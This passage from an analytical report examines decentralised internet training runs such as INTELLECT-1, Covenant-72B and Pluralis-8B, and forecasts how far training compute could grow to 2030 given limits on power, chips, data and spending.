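Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. The totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B in this table use that rule, though their developers may count operations differently.

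| Run | Developer | Parameters | Machines | Operations (FLOP) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | up to 14 servers (112 H100s) | 6 × 10^22 | 36–41% |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | more than 800 nodes | no estimate | no estimate |
| Consilience, 2025 | Nous Research | 40 billion | no estimate | 2.9 × 10^23 | no estimate |
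| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Covenant AI | 72 billion | up to 20 groups of 8 or more B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | about 105 at a time | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 26% |

INTELLECT-1 trained for 42 days in up to eight data centres on three continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports how much distance slowed the training. The chips reached 43 percent of their peak speed without any data exchanges, 41 percent with all the servers in the United States, and 36 percent with servers in Europe and Asia as well. Meta achieved a similar share when it trained Llama 3, but it had to keep 16,000 chips busy in one job, which is much harder than keeping INTELLECT-1's 112 busy.

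The 112 chips were also the most the run used at any one time. Dividing 6 × 10^22 operations by 42 days gives an average of 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which about 45 H100s could deliver at 37 percent utilisation. The run began with only four servers, and when four of twelve dropped out at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-2 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Scattered machines are much better suited to generating attempts than to ordinary training, because each machine needs only a fairly recent copy of the model and doesn't have to wait for the others. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a network that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3,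 the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting.

Nous Research allowed only approved participants to work on Consilience. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Consilience trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 percent after training with about a fifth as many operations, so a large operation count doesn't guarantee a capable model.

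Covenant-72B scored 67 percent, slightly above the 66 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text. This shows that internet training can produce a competent large model. The comparison doesn't measure how much the slow links reduced quality, because Covenant AI also had newer data and methods.

Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5 percent for Covenant-72B, meaning the share of time the chips spent computing, not the share of their peak speed they reached. In each round, a participant with eight B200 chips processed 11.8 million tokens in about 21 minutes. This equals 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, about a fifth of the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision.

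The connection speeds stated in the paper also look too low. Based on the compression figures above, each participant had to upload about 2 gigabytes per round. At the limit of 110 megabits per second, the upload alone would take 143 seconds, but the paper reports 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The times would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as high and well beyond the speed of most home connections.

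In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model that it trained in July 2025. The company doesn't state how many operations the training took, and this can't be worked out from the model's size alone, because a large model trained on little text can use less computing than a smaller one trained on more.

### Who owned the machines

Thirty sponsors, including companies and individuals, supplied INTELLECT-1's servers. Eight H100s cost more than $200,000 at the time, so individual sponsors probably rented theirs. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight B200s and earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, so they were closer to paid suppliers than to SETI@home's volunteers.

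With DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits, and training needs several times more memory. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Volunteers with consumer hardware had trained a smaller model in 22 days, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), but each of them also needed a full copy of the model.

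Pluralis Research avoided this limit by dividing its model's layers into seven stages, so that each machine held only one. The machines had to pass intermediate results from stage to stage. For a single text of 4,096 tokens, these results came to 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that the same information could be sent with a hundredth as much data. Machines working on the same stage also averaged a random 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps, while training continued.

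This approach becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation in each layer, so machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

Pluralis-8B came closest to volunteer computing. Between May and June 2026, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time, and 55 percent of them used gaming cards. But Pluralis ran another 44 machines itself, including all those in the first and last stages. The outside machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home computer has, so many were probably rented or professional servers.

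### How far it could scale

Epoch AI expects the number of machines to limit training more than slow connections will. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which would require about 64 times as much training compute. Sending changes while training continues could allow another fourfold increase in compute. If the techniques work as well together as they do separately, they would raise INTELLECT-1's total training compute to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

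Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to estimate how much hardware a network could attract. Folding@home's peak of 2.4 exaFLOP/s, sustained for 100 days, would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

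The lower end is probably too optimistic for a network of volunteers. Folding@home's scientists later estimated that its speed had been less than half the announced figure, and most of the extra volunteers soon left. The Bitcoin comparison shows only how much money a network can attract when it pays participants.

One of the starting figures is also doubtful. Epoch AI puts the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, all of Covenant-72B's training would have taken six days. The round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 20 participants, which makes the network nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre. This lower speed also fits Epoch AI's own range better, since Folding@home's peak was 30 times as high.

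A single data centre running at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the speed Epoch AI gives for a leading site, could repeat Covenant-72B's training in less than half an hour.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to the Covenant-72B paper in March 2026, the largest internet run grew only eightfold, or a little under fivefold a year, which is too slow to close the gap. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they support Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

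Large AI companies may also divide a training run among distant sites so that they don't have to find all the electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### What happens to the cost of an operation

Training over the internet costs more per operation on the same hardware. INTELLECT-1's utilisation fell from 43 to 36 percent, so each operation needed 20 percent more chip time. Pluralis-8B got 63 percent as much training per unit of peak speed as an H100 cluster would have, so it needed about 1.6 times the peak speed to do the same work.

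Checking untrusted participants further increases the computing power needed. Covenant AI tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and used only the best. On average, it had 24.4 active participants and used the work of 16.9, so it discarded almost a third of the contributions. Infrequent exchanges also reduce the model's quality.

Cheap gaming cards and idle machines could make up for some of these losses, but few data-centre GPUs are likely to sit idle when rents are as high as they were in 2026. 0G Labs advertises a 95 percent cost reduction but provides no accounts to support it. That figure would be more plausible if it excluded the price of the computers, as SETI@home's $500,000 figure did.

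The clearer benefit of training over the internet is that people who could not afford a cluster can share one. INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s would have cost $3.1 million at about $28,000 each, or roughly $100,000 per sponsor. In a forecast of training compute, this pooling affects the estimate of how much money a project can raise, but it gives no reason to assume that each dollar buys more operations.

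## Forecasts limited by money, power and chip supply

Cotra based her forecast on a budget and a trend in the price of computing. Since 2024, forecasters have also estimated how much electricity and data and how many chips a developer could obtain. According to the best-known forecast of this kind, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be possible by 2030, 400 times the size of the largest known run from 2025. Power and chip supplies have since grown at least as fast as the forecast assumed, so a run of that size now depends mainly on whether developers keep increasing their spending.

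### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years of growth would give

5 × 10^25 × 4^6 = 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Estimated supply or cause | Largest run (FLOP) |
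|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays | steps that must happen one after another | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. With servers and cooling, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

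27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 = 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, it would have 8 gigawatts for the run, slightly more than it needed.

The same run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. A single developer might get a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI thought manufacturers could make enough silicon wafers but would be limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. It expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

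The data limit is the least certain. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so that much text suits a model with 25 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, training it would take

6 × 2.5 × 10^13 × 5 × 10^14 = 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP,

which is less than half the target. Images and video might triple the data. Because a larger dataset also suits a larger model, training compute grows with the square of the data, so tripling the data would allow a run about nine times as large. The estimate leaves out text written by AI models, which could extend the supply further. Epoch AI's rough calculation is that producing enough of it would double the compute a run needs.

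Communication delays limit the size of a training run because a developer has to update the model many times in sequence. If data centres across the United States shared one run, data would spend at least 110 milliseconds in transit during each update, allowing at most about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per update, the model could train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre set a similar limit. Developers can process more tokens per update, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens improve the model little.

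### The limits in 2026

Power supply has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It estimated in 2024 that the largest company would have about 10 gigawatts for AI by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, about three years ahead of the estimate, though it could miss that target.

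The assumption that 80 percent of a company's power could go to one training run looks too high. In a later study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If one-third of a company's power went to a single training run, the company would need about 18 gigawatts in total to supply that run with 6 gigawatts.

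Estimates of the power a training run would draw in 2030 have stayed close to 6 gigawatts. The study with EPRI gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues instead extrapolated the growth of AI supercomputers. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that they project the leading machine in June 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

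Chip supply has also grown about as fast as forecast. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the number of chips produced would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each new chip by 44 percent, so the computing capacity added each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. It reports actual growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in late 2027, although the memory shortage of 2026 could delay this.

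### More chips, better chips and a larger share

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied the hardware estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean divided the growth in the leading company's computing power into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth each year | Part of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.65-fold | about two-fifths |
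| Better chips | 1.35-fold | about a quarter |
| A larger share of the world's chips | 1.5-fold | about a third |
| Together | 3.4-fold | all |

The chip count estimate assumes that factories double their packaging and memory output each year, but that newer designs are about 1.2 times as hard to make. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the world's AI computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold.

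A company's share of the world's chips has to stop growing even sooner. Dean forecast that the leading company's share would rise from about 5 percent in 2024 to as much as 20 percent at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and their computing power grows a third faster than the world's total, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's total supply.

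Dean published his forecast in April 2025, and several of his figures can be compared with later ones:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million in use |
| Power for AI worldwide, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | more than 10 gigawatts |
| Leading company's spending on computing, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | about $16 billion (OpenAI) |
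| AI data-centre spending worldwide, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "low double-digit" gigawatts (OpenAI's plan) |

The later power figure for 2025 comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026); the rest are from Epoch AI.

The figures for 2025 were fairly easy to predict, because companies had already announced their budgets for the year. The chip forecast was close, but it assumed a higher starting point and slower growth than Epoch AI's estimates. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies fewer than 7 million. Epoch AI also finds that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, well above Dean's 2.25-fold. If growth stays even close to 3.3-fold a year,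 his figure of 100 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027 will prove too low.

### A ceiling on computing per dollar

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, simulates how AI investment and economic growth affect each other over decades. Over that long a period, the price of computing can't keep falling at a constant rate, so the model sets a ceiling on how much computing a dollar can buy. It starts from an H100 that costs $40,000 and runs at its peak speed for a year:

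10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds / $40,000 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP,

which the model rounds to 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. This leaves out servers, electricity and utilisation. By the end of 2025, an average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP a year on the same basis.

The ceiling comes from the energy that a computation needs. Epoch AI had estimated that conventional chips could eventually perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. If electricity fell from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules:

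5 × 10^15 × 3.6 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations per dollar.

The model rounds this down to 10^24 and spreads it over a ten-year life, giving 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value.

That ceiling is probably too high, because the energy estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic and the starting value is for 16-bit. The paper gives a 16-bit efficiency of 3 × 10^14 operations per joule but doesn't use it. Using it would lower the ceiling to about 10^22. The calculation also implies that a chip will cost no more than the electricity it uses over ten years, whereas electricity is now only about 7 percent of the annual cost of an AI data centre. The paper acknowledges that other limits may apply first, and lets users set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25.

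The ceiling makes little difference to a forecast for 2030. In *GATE*, hardware improves more slowly as it gets closer to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. If improvement starts at the model's initial rate of 27.5 percent a year, and research effort would otherwise keep that rate constant, computing per dollar rises 3.7-fold in five years with the higher ceiling, 3.6-fold with the lower one and fourfold with no ceiling.

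In *GATE*, computing also becomes more expensive when the world buys it quickly. With the default settings, adding capacity at a rate of 100 percent of the existing stock per year costs ten times as much per unit as adding it very slowly. No increase that large happened in 2025, when the stock tripled and new chips gave far more performance per dollar than the previous year's. The rise in rents in 2026 is better evidence that rapid growth can push prices up, but it was much smaller than tenfold.

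### What is known about current training runs

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, which made the estimate, also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Grok 4 was therefore somewhat ahead of the fourfold annual growth assumed in the 2024 forecast.

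Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models (those whose developers don't release the parameters) from after early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5. In Dean's scenario, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP ends in February 2026, and public data can't confirm or rule out a run of that size.

The size of the largest data centres at least indicates how large a training run was possible. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. However, that much hardware may be doing several jobs at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the five developers with the most computing power, but counts research, training and running models together.

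### What counts as training

Until about 2024, most training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts for reinforcement learning and for generating training data with other models. Dean's guess for the leading company in 2026 shows how much the definition matters:

| What is included | Operations in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.4 × 10^27 |
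| Pre-training and later training, mostly reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Both, plus generating training data | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| All the company's computing | 4 × 10^28 |

The training figures differ by a factor of almost four. Dean expected the mix of compute in training runs to keep changing, with pre-training falling from 60 percent in 2024 to 5 percent by late 2027.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from the number of chips. Much of it goes to running the model to generate attempts at problems, and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Dean assumes 10 percent utilisation for serving customers and 30 percent for the company's computing as a whole. If generating attempts is as inefficient as serving customers, the same chips perform a third as many operations, and an estimate based on normal training would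 be three times too high.

The compute used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing at its rapid early rate without becoming much more expensive. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. Increasing it a hundredfold only about doubles the total, but the next hundredfold increase makes the total about 50 times as large. A forecaster who extended the early trend would greatly overestimate what developers could afford.

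Developers can also improve results without training a larger model, by having the model use more computing on each task. In *GATE*'s default settings, using 100 times as much computing per task has the same effect as a training run ten times as large, up to a limit. If developers do this, training compute could fall short of a forecast even if their total computing grows as predicted.

### The case for slower growth

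The largest companies already spend nearly as much on AI data centres as they earn. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Companies can borrow to invest more than they earn, but only if lenders and shareholders believe that AI will be profitable.

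Spending would have to grow even faster once the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. For their computing power to quadruple each year while performance per dollar grew by 49 percent, worldwide spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world economy. Epoch AI considers such an increase feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that speedup, it still expects progress to continue, because a constant budget would add chips every year and those chips would keep improving.

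*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that developers can't keep increasing training compute at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. It also forecasts that natural text data will run out at about the same time. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, so an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

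The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress in AI to slow even if computing power keeps growing. One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning improves only some abilities, mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought larger pre-training runs and a wave of new hardware would still bring gains in the short term.

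Ord's other reason is that each improvement takes far more compute than the last. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error in a model's predictions takes a million times as much compute. By that rule, a tenfold increase reduces the error by only about 11 percent. A millionfold increase takes about ten years if training compute grows fourfold a year, but about 41 years if budgets stay fixed and performance per dollar grows by 40 percent a year. The rule doesn't measure how useful a given reduction in error is, and Epoch AI noted in a 2024 study that larger training runs had consistently made models more capable.

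### The case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power, investment, data and energy use will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists the main risks to this growth as a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. It adds that growth could also depart from the trend if AI automates much of AI research.

Spending in 2026 fits this view so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and performance per dollar has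 grown by 49 percent a year. Together, these are enough for the 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing capacity.

Supporters of this view also argue that the potential return justifies much more spending. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study, so investing trillions would make sense if AI could do even a modest part of their work. Electricity is unlikely to make this unaffordable, according to the same study, because power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips in 2030 even if developers had to pay for new power stations. But money can't remove every delay, since new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to complete.

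### A projection to 2030

Future training compute depends heavily on spending, as a projection that starts from Grok 4 shows. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would have cost about $500 million at the late-2025 rate of roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar, including servers and networks. If performance per dollar grows by 40 percent a year, it will rise 5.4-fold in the five years to mid-2030. The table combines that gain with three assumptions about spending. The last column measures growth on a logarithmic scale.

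| Spending on the largest run | Cost in 2030 | Training compute in 2030 (FLOP) | Part of the growth due to price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year throughout | $49 billion | 2.6 × 10^29 | 27% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year until mid-2027, then 1.7-fold | $15 billion | 8 × 10^28 | 33% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year until mid-2027, then stays level | $3 billion | 1.7 × 10^28 | 48% |

The choice of spending assumption changes the result by a factor of 16, while raising the growth in performance per dollar from 30 to 49 percent a year changes it only by a factor of two.

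The compute in the first row slightly exceeds Epoch AI's 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The $49 billion cost covers only the part of the hardware's life that the run uses. If the run lasted six months and the hardware two years, the developer would need about $200 billion of equipment, the same as Pilz and colleagues' figure for the leading supercomputer of 2030.

The last row could be too low even if spending levels off, because companies have already built enough hardware for a run of that size. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 1.7 × 10^28 operations in about 11 months.
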